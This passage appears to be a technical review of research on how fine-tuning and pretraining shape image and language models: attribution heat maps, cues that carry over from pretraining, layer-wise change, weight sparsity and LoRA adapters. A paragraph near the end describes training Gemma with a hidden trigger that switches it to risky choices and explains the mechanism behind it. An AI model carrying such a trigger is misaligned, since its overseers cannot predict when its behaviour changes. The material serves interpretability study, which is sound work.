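Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that explanations differed greatly depending on how the final classification layer was trained, even though every earlier feature stayed the same. They froze several pretrained image networks and trained new classification layers on top, which held less than 10 per cent of each model's parameters. For each network they compared two losses. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the class probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

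To test the heat maps, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and asked for an explanation of one class at a time. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. In a two-by-two grid, attribution spread evenly would score 25 per cent. These are the results for LRP on ResNet-50, a standard image network, after four kinds of pretraining that do not use class labels:

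| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 19% | 51% |

Their proposed mechanism starts from a property of cross-entropy. The layer gives each class c a score y_c = w_c · a, where a is the list of features from the frozen network and w_c holds the weights for that class. It then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount δ to every score changes nothing:

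exp(y_c + δ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ + δ) = exp(y_c) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Adding the same vector Δw to the weights of every class raises each score by δ = Δw · a. Infinitely many classification layers therefore give identical predictions and losses, so the loss does not determine which one training produces. Most attribution methods, however, explain the score of a single class, which depends on Δw.

In an invented example, a network has two features, whiskers and grass, and both equal 1 for a particular photograph. The weights are (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "dog", so the scores are 2 and 0 and the probability of "cat" is 0.88. The whiskers account for the whole cat score. Adding (0, 3) to both sets of weights changes the scores to 5 and 3 but leaves the probability at 0.88. An explanation of the cat score now attributes 2 points to the whiskers and 3 to the grass, so the grass seems to be the main reason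 for the answer, although it raises both scores equally and has no effect on the choice between them.

Binary cross-entropy penalises this shift, because a score of 3 for "dog" means a high predicted probability that the photograph shows a dog. In the example, the loss rises from 0.82 to 3.06. Gairola and colleagues also built two layers for a real network that gave the same predictions on every image, but the heat maps scored 65.7 per cent with one layer and 11.9 per cent with the other.

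This is purely misattribution, since the two models make every decision in the same way. In principle, it can be fixed by explaining the difference between two class scores, so that Δw cancels out. In the example, the difference between "cat" and "dog" comes entirely from the whiskers under either set of weights. The gains in the table are harder to interpret. A layer trained with binary cross-entropy is not equivalent to one trained with cross-entropy, so its heat maps may be better partly because it relies on different features.

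Two common methods, Input×Gradient and GradCAM, improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the network and the method. Accuracy changed by little more than a point.

Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the last layer is trained matters much more than the pretraining scheme, since no scheme was consistently best. Their LRP scores support a weaker claim, because both had large effects. Changing the loss added 18 to 40 points, but with the loss held fixed, the pretraining schemes still differed by up to 33 points under cross-entropy and 41 under binary cross-entropy. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the brain-scan benchmark, because they compared different ways of learning from everyday images, whereas Oliveira and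 colleagues compared everyday images with brain scans.

More recent work also finds a lasting effect of earlier training. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, took an ImageNet-trained vision transformer and trained one copy to name bird species and another to help write captions. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way to name the species, without freezing the earlier layers. The final accuracies were close, at 85.7 per cent for the first copy and 84.7 per cent for the second, but 68.5 per cent of the first copy's attribution fell on the background, compared with 61.4 per cent of the second's.

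Caption training also reduced the background's share on a second dataset, of cats and dogs, from 52.8 to 47.9 per cent. The bird captions did not mention the background, which might explain the difference for birds, but the cat and dog captions did describe the surroundings. Covering the most highly scored parts of the image also lowered the caption-trained models' confidence faster, which makes it more likely that the heat maps reflect a real difference in what the models use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because with a larger transformer one of the two attribution methods showed almost no difference in background share (68.7 against 68.0 per cent).

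### Cues that survive fine-tuning

A cue learned in pretraining can affect a decision even if no fine-tuning image contains it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explained why with a simple linear classifier. Each training step changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y) x

where x is the training example, y is its label (0 or 1) and σ is the logistic function. The change always points along x. If no example has any component in some direction v, training never alters w · v, which is how strongly the classifier responds to v. In the same way, if no fine-tuning photograph activated a ruler detector, training would leave the weight on it unchanged.

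This argument applies to a linear model that keeps its old weights. Salman and colleagues experimented with deep networks and replaced the last layer, so an old cue could affect the answer only through the features in earlier layers. They added a yellow square, as the cue, to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the altered collection, then fine-tuned it on other image datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and no yellow squares. They measured the probability that adding the square to a correctly classified test image would make the classification wrong.

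They compared retraining only the last layer with retraining the whole network, then moved on to naturally occurring cues. In one experiment, all the dogs in the pretraining images appeared with people and none of the cats did, while the fine-tuning set had 485 cats and 485 dogs, all without people. In another, the task was to tell old faces from young ones. The pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. One of the fine-tuning sets had 2,500 of each.

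| Cue from pretraining | Fine-tuning images | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Cue persists | Cue persists, but more weakly |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly across classes | Cue persists in part | Cue removed |
| People as a sign of dogs | No people | Cue persists | Cue persists |
| Gender as a sign of age | Men and women, equally many old and young | Cue persists | Cue persists |

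Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally in ImageNet. A yellow circle pushes an ImageNet network towards "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern pushes it towards "chain-link fence". They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes include neither object. Overlaying the circle or the pattern on the test images shifted the fine-tuned network's predictions heavily towards one class, but did not affect a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

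Two results limit what we can conclude from this. Planting the yellow square in more of the pretraining images made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned network. Most of the experiments also used ResNet-18, a small network. When Salman and colleagues tried other architectures on CIFAR-10, the yellow square still affected them if only the last layer was trained, but after full retraining they were more robust to it than ResNet-18 was.

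Cues like these are easy to miss. An analyst who looks through the CIFAR-10 training images will not find a tennis ball, and heat maps for ordinary test images won't reveal the cue because those images contain no yellow circle. To find the cue, the analyst would have to suspect it and add it to an image, or compare the model with one trained from scratch.

### Overwriting the cues with new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They retrained all layers in every experiment. To see how often a bias carries over, they pretrained one network to classify faces as male or female, and three others on less gendered attributes, such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images to recognise 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false positives,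 where the network detects an attribute that isn't there.

The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than each of the other three on four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). More fine-tuning data closed the gap, at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the make-up of the fine-tuning data while keeping the test data fixed. In the eye-bags task, women made up 20 per cent of the people with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a MoCo-pretrained network on 1,024 images with this proportion, and on sets of the same size where that proportion was higher. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

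| Women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Difference in false positives, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Giving existing images more or less weight also helped. At the equivalent of 30 per cent, the difference in false positives shrank from −0.45 to −0.34, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A related problem arises with objects that pretraining rarely covered. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on 128 images to recognise household objects from around the world. When they raised the share of geographically varied images from 10 to 20 per cent, accuracy on such images rose from 8.4 to 21.7 per cent. A network pretrained on a more varied collection reached only 13.1 per cent with the original 10 per cent share.

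These results show that changing the fine-tuning data can reduce a model's bias, but they don't show how much of that bias came from pretraining. In the eye-bags task, the fine-tuning data themselves linked eye bags to men, so weakening that link would reduce the bias even in a network with no bias from pretraining.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since two of the natural cues in the table above survived full retraining. The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter at least as much. The two studies agree that nothing trains the network to ignore a yellow square if the data contain none, and that full retraining removes the cue once squares appear equally often in every class.

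The age experiment is harder to reconcile, because gender still affected the answers after full retraining on 10,000 balanced images. Perhaps this is because pretraining had taught the network to use gender for the same task it later had to perform. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender, but not to use it as a sign of eye bags.

Fine-tuning can sometimes correct a model even when its earlier layers are frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer helped networks overcome misleading cues. In the comparable experiments, however, Kirichenko and colleagues had about 130,000 face images to train on.

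### Swapping the instruction data of two language models

Researchers later studied the same question in language models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists first described in people. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To measure it, they asked a model to choose a budget share, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

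They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the instruction datasets that developers had used for them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used LoRA, repeated each combination with three random seeds, and called the procedure cross-tuning. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores across the 32 biases if the biases came from that data, while models with the same base should have similar scores if the biases came from the base model.

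Itzhak and colleagues found that the models grouped more by base model than by instruction data. They measured how well each grouping fits using the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a good deal. Models with different bases were on average 12 per cent farther apart than models with the same base, while the difference for instruction data was 4 per cent. In a more detailed comparison, of answers to individual scenarios, the instruction data also had a small but statistically significant effect.

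"Planted in pretraining" may overstate the case, because the base models showed little of some biases before fine-tuning. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before its original fine-tuning to −0.32 afterwards, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models positive ones. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, and the base model largely determined its direction. A researcher who tested only the base models would have missed the bias, and nobody could have predicted its direction from the instruction data alone.

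OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining data from that of the model's design. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, some on Tulu-2 and some on a different instruction dataset, ShareGPT. The models again grouped by base model. Llama-2 and Mistral are much closer in size and design than OLMo and T5 are, so architecture is a less likely explanation. The result also shows that the pattern isn't limited to LoRA.

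## Where in a language model fine-tuning makes its changes

In the image experiments, researchers chose which layers could change. Developers of language models often train every layer, so researchers have to compare the model before and after fine-tuning to find where it changed. They have compared activations, dictionary features and weights, and have reached different conclusions about how deep the changes go.

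### Change that grows towards the output

Merchant and colleagues observed in 2020 that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations mostly in the layers near the output. They suspected this was just because those layers received the largest updates. Training works backwards from the error at the output, and the correction signal, called the gradient, can shrink before it reaches the earlier layers.

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this suspicion with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Thirteen of the models were transformers. Billa fed the same 290 texts to each model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the activations at seven depths, and used two measures to compare them.

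The first measure, Procrustes distance, compares two tables of activations, X from before fine-tuning and Y from after, with one row per text. Billa centred both tables, scaled them to the same overall size and found the rotation R that brings Y closest to X. The distance is the remaining difference, ‖X − YR‖. It is 0 if the tables differ only by a rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated.

CKA (centred kernel alignment) instead compares how similar each text's activation is to every other text's within each model. It is the cosine between the two models' lists of similarities, so it is 1 when the pattern of similarities is the same in both models. Billa measured change as 1 − CKA. If fine-tuning rotated all activations in the same way, both measures would show no change, even though a probe fitted to the base model would then use the wrong directions.

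When Billa trained BERT further on filling in masked words, the Procrustes distance rose steadily from 0.066 near the input to 0.330 at the output. A straight line fitted to the seven values has a slope of 0.265. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary training methods. The training setup favoured this result in some of these runs, since Billa froze the lower half of the layers in 38 of them and gave later layers a higher learning rate in another 38. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs where every layer had the same learning rate.

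The last layer's share of the change depends on the measure. By 1 − CKA, the last layer accounted for 41 per cent of the change in BERT and all of it in OPT, a 125-million-weight model from Meta. This concentration is partly a result of the formula, because 1 − CKA shrinks with the square of a small change, so a change half as large counts a quarter as much. By Procrustes distance, the last layer accounted for 56 per cent of the change in OPT trained on next-token prediction (0.278 of a total of 0.500 across the seven distances).

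### Giving every layer the same relative update

To separate the pattern from the size of the updates, Billa introduced an "equal-step" control. After each training step, it rescales every layer's update so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

So a layer whose weights have a norm of 50 receives an update with a norm of 0.05, wherever it sits in the network. The update keeps its direction. If the slope were caused only by larger updates near the output, it should disappear.

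| Model | Training objective | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110M weights | Masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium, 345M | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT, 125M | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT, 1.3B | Next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia, 160M | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | Next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| OPT, 125M | Telling sentences apart | 0.332 | −0.233 |

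Unequal updates therefore can't be the whole cause in BERT or GPT-2, but they might be in the small Pythia model. Billa connects the difference to how the layers are built. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, each layer's attention step feeds into a second processing step, and the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 tests. In Pythia and CodeGen, the two steps work side by side on the same input, and the slope stayed positive in only 3 of 8 tests, one of them barely above zero (0.018). The distinction didn't hold at larger sizes, where Pythia had the steeper slope. With only two sizes per family, we can't tell how the pattern develops beyond them.

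The negative slope in the last row likely has a separate explanation. When left-to-right models are trained to tell sentences apart, their early layers receive almost no gradient. The control scales this tiny signal, which is mostly noise, up to full size. The slope may therefore have vanished because of the control, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

The zero for the small Pythia model comes from fitting a straight line to distances that rose from 0.373 near the input to 0.956 at 40 per cent of the depth, then fell to 0.479 at the output. The line is flat even though some depths changed much more than others. Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to keep the total change comparable to that of ordinary training, but ordinary training had changed this model by only 0.088 at 40 per cent of the depth. The controlled run therefore changed the model much more, as well as more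 evenly, than ordinary training did.

Even where activations still change more in later layers, this doesn't show that the late layers handle the new task. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so its activations reflect changes in those layers as well as its own. Activation changes could therefore grow from layer to layer even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights by the same amount.

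Billa's smaller experiments give another reason for caution. In one, Billa unfroze BERT from the output downwards until its loss came within 5 per cent of the loss from full fine-tuning. Judging whether two sentences were consecutive took one layer, predicting masked words took six of the 12, and telling sentences apart took all 12, though 5 per cent is a strict test for that last task because its loss is close to zero. Yet in all three cases the activations had changed most near the output. In another experiment, LoRA adapters in the BERT layers that had changed most did worse at predicting masked words than adapters in randomly chosen layers, with a loss of 2.44 against 2.31. But on Mamba, one of the two models that are not transformers, placing adapters by measured change did better in five of six comparisons.

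These runs used Wikipedia text and objectives close to pretraining, with no instruction tuning or RLHF. The measured change also depends on the test texts. Merchant and colleagues found that a BERT model fine-tuned on a dataset of sentence pairs stayed close to the base model on Wikipedia sentences but changed much more on texts from that dataset.

### Similar activations, different features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned four copies of a base model, each on a different dataset. The base model was Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and was already instruction-tuned. The tool-calling dataset had 50 examples, and the other three had 2,000 each. Chopra compared the copies' activations with the base model's, both directly and through the base model's sparse autoencoders, which stayed fixed. The table gives the cosine similarity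 between each copy and the base model after training.

| Fine-tuning data | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

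Part of the explanation is that a cosine of 0.96 leaves room for a real change, especially if most of the activation is the same for every text. Two activations of equal length with that cosine are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28 per cent as long as either one.

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. One is always 10, and the other two measure how strongly two features are present. Fine-tuning changes the activation from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), completely replacing one feature with the other. The cosine between the two activations is still 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts a constant before computing the features, which can remove the 10. The remaining numbers change from (2, 0) to (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.

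A very small change in the activations can cause the same drop. The Gemma autoencoders set a feature to zero unless its reading exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the readings move from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1), the features change from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1). Their cosine is again 0, but the cosine of the full activations, with the 10 included, is 0.9996. The two models would have no active features in common, even though the next layer receives nearly the same numbers.

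Chopra interprets the drop in feature cosine to 0.557 as a rewriting of narrow parts of the model. Some of the drop probably does reflect rewriting, since the raw activations at layer 22 also moved. But the feature cosine alone can't distinguish rewritten features from those that changed because they happened to be near their thresholds. Passing random activation shifts of the same length through the same autoencoder would give a useful baseline.

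Chopra also reports that safety data disturbed early layers more than the other datasets did. Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the base model's activations along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. For safety data, 30 features switched at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other datasets had at least as many switched features at layer 22 as at layer 7.

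This finding is weaker than it sounds. Chopra kept the ten most frequently switched features for each outlier direction, so the figures of 30 and 10 represent only three directions and one. One of the three accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how layer 7 changed. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite of the finding. Safety data changed layer 7 slightly less than sentence pairs or mathematics did, and changed layer 22 far more than layer 7. The base model had also already had instruction training, so the experiment can't show where a model first learns to refuse. Finding out what happens to the features behind refusals would require interventions.

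The labels on the switched features can also mislead. At layer 22, ten features switched after training on sentence pairs, and another language model categorised four of them as computer code, although the task contained no code. Fine-tuning may have disturbed code features as a side effect, or the features may do something broader than their labels suggest. An analyst who took the labels at face value might wrongly explain the model's answers in terms of programming.

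### Few changed weights after reinforcement learning

Weight comparisons seem to show that reinforcement learning, at least, makes much more local changes. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, whereas supervised training changed most of them. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86 per cent of the weights were still unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The changes were spread about evenly over the layers, except for the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

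The training method does not explain the difference between the two groups, however. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised training on answers the model had generated, 91.2 per cent of the weights stayed the same. With DPO on text unlike the model's own, only about 7 per cent did.

Number formats account for much of the effect. Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its own size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps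 in the same direction. Until then, the training software adds up the small steps in a more precise copy of the weight.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-bit and 16-bit copies of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model during training. At each step, more than 99 per cent of the weights changed in the 32-bit copy, but only about 0.6 per cent changed in the 16-bit copy, because most of the changes were too small for the 16-bit format to represent. In an 8-bit format, the share was 0.07 per cent.

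Over a whole training run, some of these steps add up to visible changes in the stored weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changes again with a test suited to bfloat16. They found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised training. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The two methods do differ in how many stored weights they change, but largely because reinforcement learning makes smaller changes.

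Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is not the full explanation, because the visible changes occur in similar places across training runs. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model and used different data. In one attention matrix, they looked at the weights that at least one of two runs had changed. On average, both runs had changed 58 per cent of these weights, compared with the 43 per cent expected by chance. The pretrained model seems to influence which weights visibly change, whatever new data it is trained on.

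### Why nearly full rank tells us little

The rank of an update counts the directions in which fine-tuning changes the model, and it counts weak directions the same as strong ones. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, which suggests a change in almost every direction. However, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that random noise scores 99.6 per cent on a similar count.

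Altaf therefore also used stable rank, which is the total squared strength of all directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. After supervised training of a small Qwen model, the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The strongest direction held 4.2 per cent of the update's squared strength, compared with 0.6 per cent in noise. So the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. Rounding can produce many of the weak ones. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2, a 1-billion-weight open model, only 3 per cent of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

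We cannot tell what a model learned from the size or shape of an update. Altaf added random noise to a 600-million-weight Qwen base model, matching the noise in each matrix to the size of the real post-training update. The model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent, whereas the real update produced a chat model that scored 64.5 per cent.

In another test, Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped, which left no overall preference to learn. The first model preferred the better answer in 65 per cent of new pairs and the second in 51 per cent, about chance. Their updates were the same size and had almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum). An analyst who saw only the weight changes could hardly have told which model had learned a preference.

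### Why few changed weights can still change the features

When a weight matrix changes by ΔW, the i-th number in the layer's output changes by

Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ xⱼ

where x is the layer's input. Suppose the input has 4,096 numbers and training changed a tenth of the weights in every row. Each output number then depends on about 410 changed weights. If their effects mostly cancel, the output hardly moves, but if they line up with a common pattern in the inputs, many small changes add up to a large one. Every output number can change, although 90 per cent of the weights did not.

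The changed output is the next layer's input, and that layer has changed weights of its own. A feature in layer 20 could therefore respond to different texts even if training had left every weight in layer 20 alone. Nor does a high rank guarantee a noticeable effect on a given input, since most of the directions it counts may be very weak. (LoRA restricts the possible directions much more strictly, but its effect on features also has to be measured in the activations.)

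A change to most of a model's weights also doesn't imply a large change in its activations. Supervised training usually changes most of the weights, and Chopra trained all of Gemma's, yet the activations at layer 7 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with those of the original model. Counting the changed weights therefore doesn't show whether a model kept its old features or replaced them.

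### From measurements to a particular decision

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a language model on past cases, and the model rejects a claim. The share of weights that fine-tuning changed and the rank of the update are the same for every claim the model reads, so they can't explain why it rejected this claim and approved another.

A profile of activation changes comes somewhat closer to explaining the rejection. If the insurer measured it on a sample of claims, it could say, for example, that the two models differ more at layer 22 than at layer 7 on claims like these. It could not conclude that the model decided at layer 22, because the difference there may have come from lower layers or have no effect on the verdict. A low similarity between SAE features would be a reason to check the old labels before using them to explain the rejection, but it would not identify the feature responsible.

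If the insurer froze the embeddings and the first ten layers, the base and fine-tuned models compute identical activations through layer 10 for every claim. Any feature in layer 10 then comes from the base model, although fine-tuning may have changed how later layers use it. We can't be sure that a feature comes from the base model if only 90 per cent of its layer's weights are unchanged.

To test the layers that did change, the insurer could run the rejected claim through both models and copy the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, as Ciaperoni and colleagues did with medical advice. If copying the activations at some layer changes the decision, the difference between the models at that layer matters for this claim. The insurer would still need to find out what that difference represents and which earlier layers contributed to it.

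## Whether LoRA adapters add new features or a constant shift

LoRA makes it easier to study what fine-tuning added, because the original weights stay frozen and everything new is in the two matrices B and A. Researchers can switch the adapter off, average its output or examine that output token by token.

Two recent studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about what LoRA adapters add to a model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that an adapter mostly adds the same vector whatever the input, and that this vector pushes the base model into using an ability it already had. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, reports that adapters add features almost unrelated to the base model's, and warns that tools built for the base model may miss them. An analyst can explain most decisions of a LoRA-tuned model with the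 base model's features if the constant-shift account is right, but every adapter may need its own feature dictionary if adapters add new features.

### Splitting an adapter's output in two

At each matrix it adapts, LoRA adds a vector a(x) = ΔW z(x). Here ΔW is the product BA, and z(x) is the activation that enters the matrix on input x, normally at the last token of the prompt. If μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, then

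a(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and Gröger and colleagues call it the shared component. The second is the input-specific component, which averages to zero. Because of that, the squared lengths of the two add up:

E‖a(x)‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + E‖ΔW(z(x) − μ)‖²

For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has A = (0.1, 0.5), and two inputs have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Multiplying by A gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the adapter adds 1.5B for the first input and 0.5B for the second. The shared component is the average, B, and the input-specific component is ±0.5B. The shared component accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent, of the average squared length of the adapter's output.

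Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for 18 language models, most of them already instruction-tuned. Seventeen of the 26 benchmarks were tasks with labelled answers, such as classifying news articles or answering graduate-level exam questions. The other nine were behaviours, made up of four traits (such as answering in French or as a pirate), three transformations (such as repeating the input) and two arbitrary rules, which they call maps. In one map, a fixed table assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model had to answer with the word for the input's first letter.

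The shared component accounted for 89 per cent of the squared length of the adapters' output. To test whether the models relied on it, Gröger and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they replaced each adapter's output with the shared component alone. In the other, they subtracted the shared component and left the rest. The table shows the share of the adapter's improvement over the base model that remained in each test.

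| Benchmarks | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Maps (arbitrary rules) | 74% | 26% |

Most of the adapter's gain came from its effect while the model processed the prompt. On six of the tasks, an adapter active only on the prompt's tokens kept 83 per cent of the gain, and one active only on the answer's tokens kept 12 per cent.

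### The shift adapter

If a constant vector is enough, developers could train one directly instead of training LoRA's matrices. Gröger and colleagues did this with a "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector b to the output of each layer, at every position and for every input. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this means training 43,008 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for rank-8 LoRA.

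The base models' average accuracy over the 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.620. The shift adapter raised it to 0.746 and rank-8 LoRA to 0.745, and the two differed by no more than 0.012 on any task. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its accuracy by only 0.003, so the extra capacity helped little here. Full fine-tuning reached 0.718, which suggests these tasks favour small updates.

Gröger and colleagues trained the LoRA and the shift adapter separately, but the two also learned related directions. The cosine between LoRA's shared component and the shift adapter's vector was 0.64 on the tasks, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights.

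Earlier work on a smaller scale had found similar evidence. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn something their training data only imply. For example, the researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in scenarios that never mentioned risk, and the model could then report that it was a risk-taker. They put a LoRA adapter on a single layer and compared the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors lay along the same line. Replacing the adapter with one fixed vector reproduced much of the effect.

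Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, because the model has to write out a long solution. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only constant vectors with reinforcement learning came close to full fine-tuning in nearly every combination of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, so an update that depends on the input probably helps a little on such problems.

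### What the base model still computes

If an adapter adds the same vector b to the activation h(x) for every input x, and G stands for all the frozen layers after that point, the model's answers to two inputs are G(h(x₁) + b) and G(h(x₂) + b). These can differ only because h(x₁) and h(x₂) differ, and the frozen base model computes both. If an insurer had tuned its model with such an adapter, the adapter could not detect a suspicious invoice. Any explanation of why the model rejected one claim and approved another would have to rest on how the base model processes the two claims.

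Running the two claims through the unmodified base model, however, may not show which distinctions matter after the shift. Suppose a frozen neuron outputs max(0, h − 5), and the two claims give h = 1 and h = 3. In the base model, the neuron outputs 0 for both. A shift of 4 changes the inputs to 5 and 7, so the outputs become 0 and 2. The base model's frozen weights compute this difference, but it appears only after the shift. An analyst can use the base model's features if they measure them in the shifted model and check that the old labels still fit.

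Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. Adding a single vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on new examples of the same kind, with accuracy close to 100 per cent. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When they restored the base model's attention queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

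For LoRA itself, the conclusion holds only approximately, because its input-specific component is not zero and could contribute to the difference between two answers.

### Was the ability already there?

Gröger and colleagues go further and conclude that adaptation mainly activates expertise the base model already has. Their own results give several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

The adapter kept 85 per cent of its gain without the input-specific component and 61 per cent without the shared one. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the two components must be partly interchangeable. Suppose the right answer trails a wrong one by 1 point, and the shared component would raise it by 1.5 points and the input-specific component by 1.2. Either one alone corrects the answer, so each appears to keep the whole gain. Gröger and colleagues also tried two other ways of removing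 the shared component, which kept 84 and 75 per cent of the gain. In the 84 per cent case, the adapter lost about as much as it did without its input-specific component.

Averaging over the two orders in which the parts might be added, as in the ruler example, credits the shared component with (85 + 39)/2, or 62 per cent of the task gain, under the main removal method. Under the most lenient method, the share is (85 + 16)/2, or about half. There is good evidence that the shared component is enough for most of the gain, but whether most of the gain comes from it depends on how one removes it.

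The changes also point in nearly the same direction partly because activations have a large average, which any linear map passes on. In the earlier example, an adapter with A = (1, 1) would add 11B to one input and 9B to the other, so the shared component would hold 99 per cent of the squared length without any training. Gröger and colleagues checked this on real models by comparing the change in each input's activations with the average change. The cosine was 0.91 for trained adapters on the tasks and 0.84 for adapters with random weights, so the interventions are much better evidence than these cosines.

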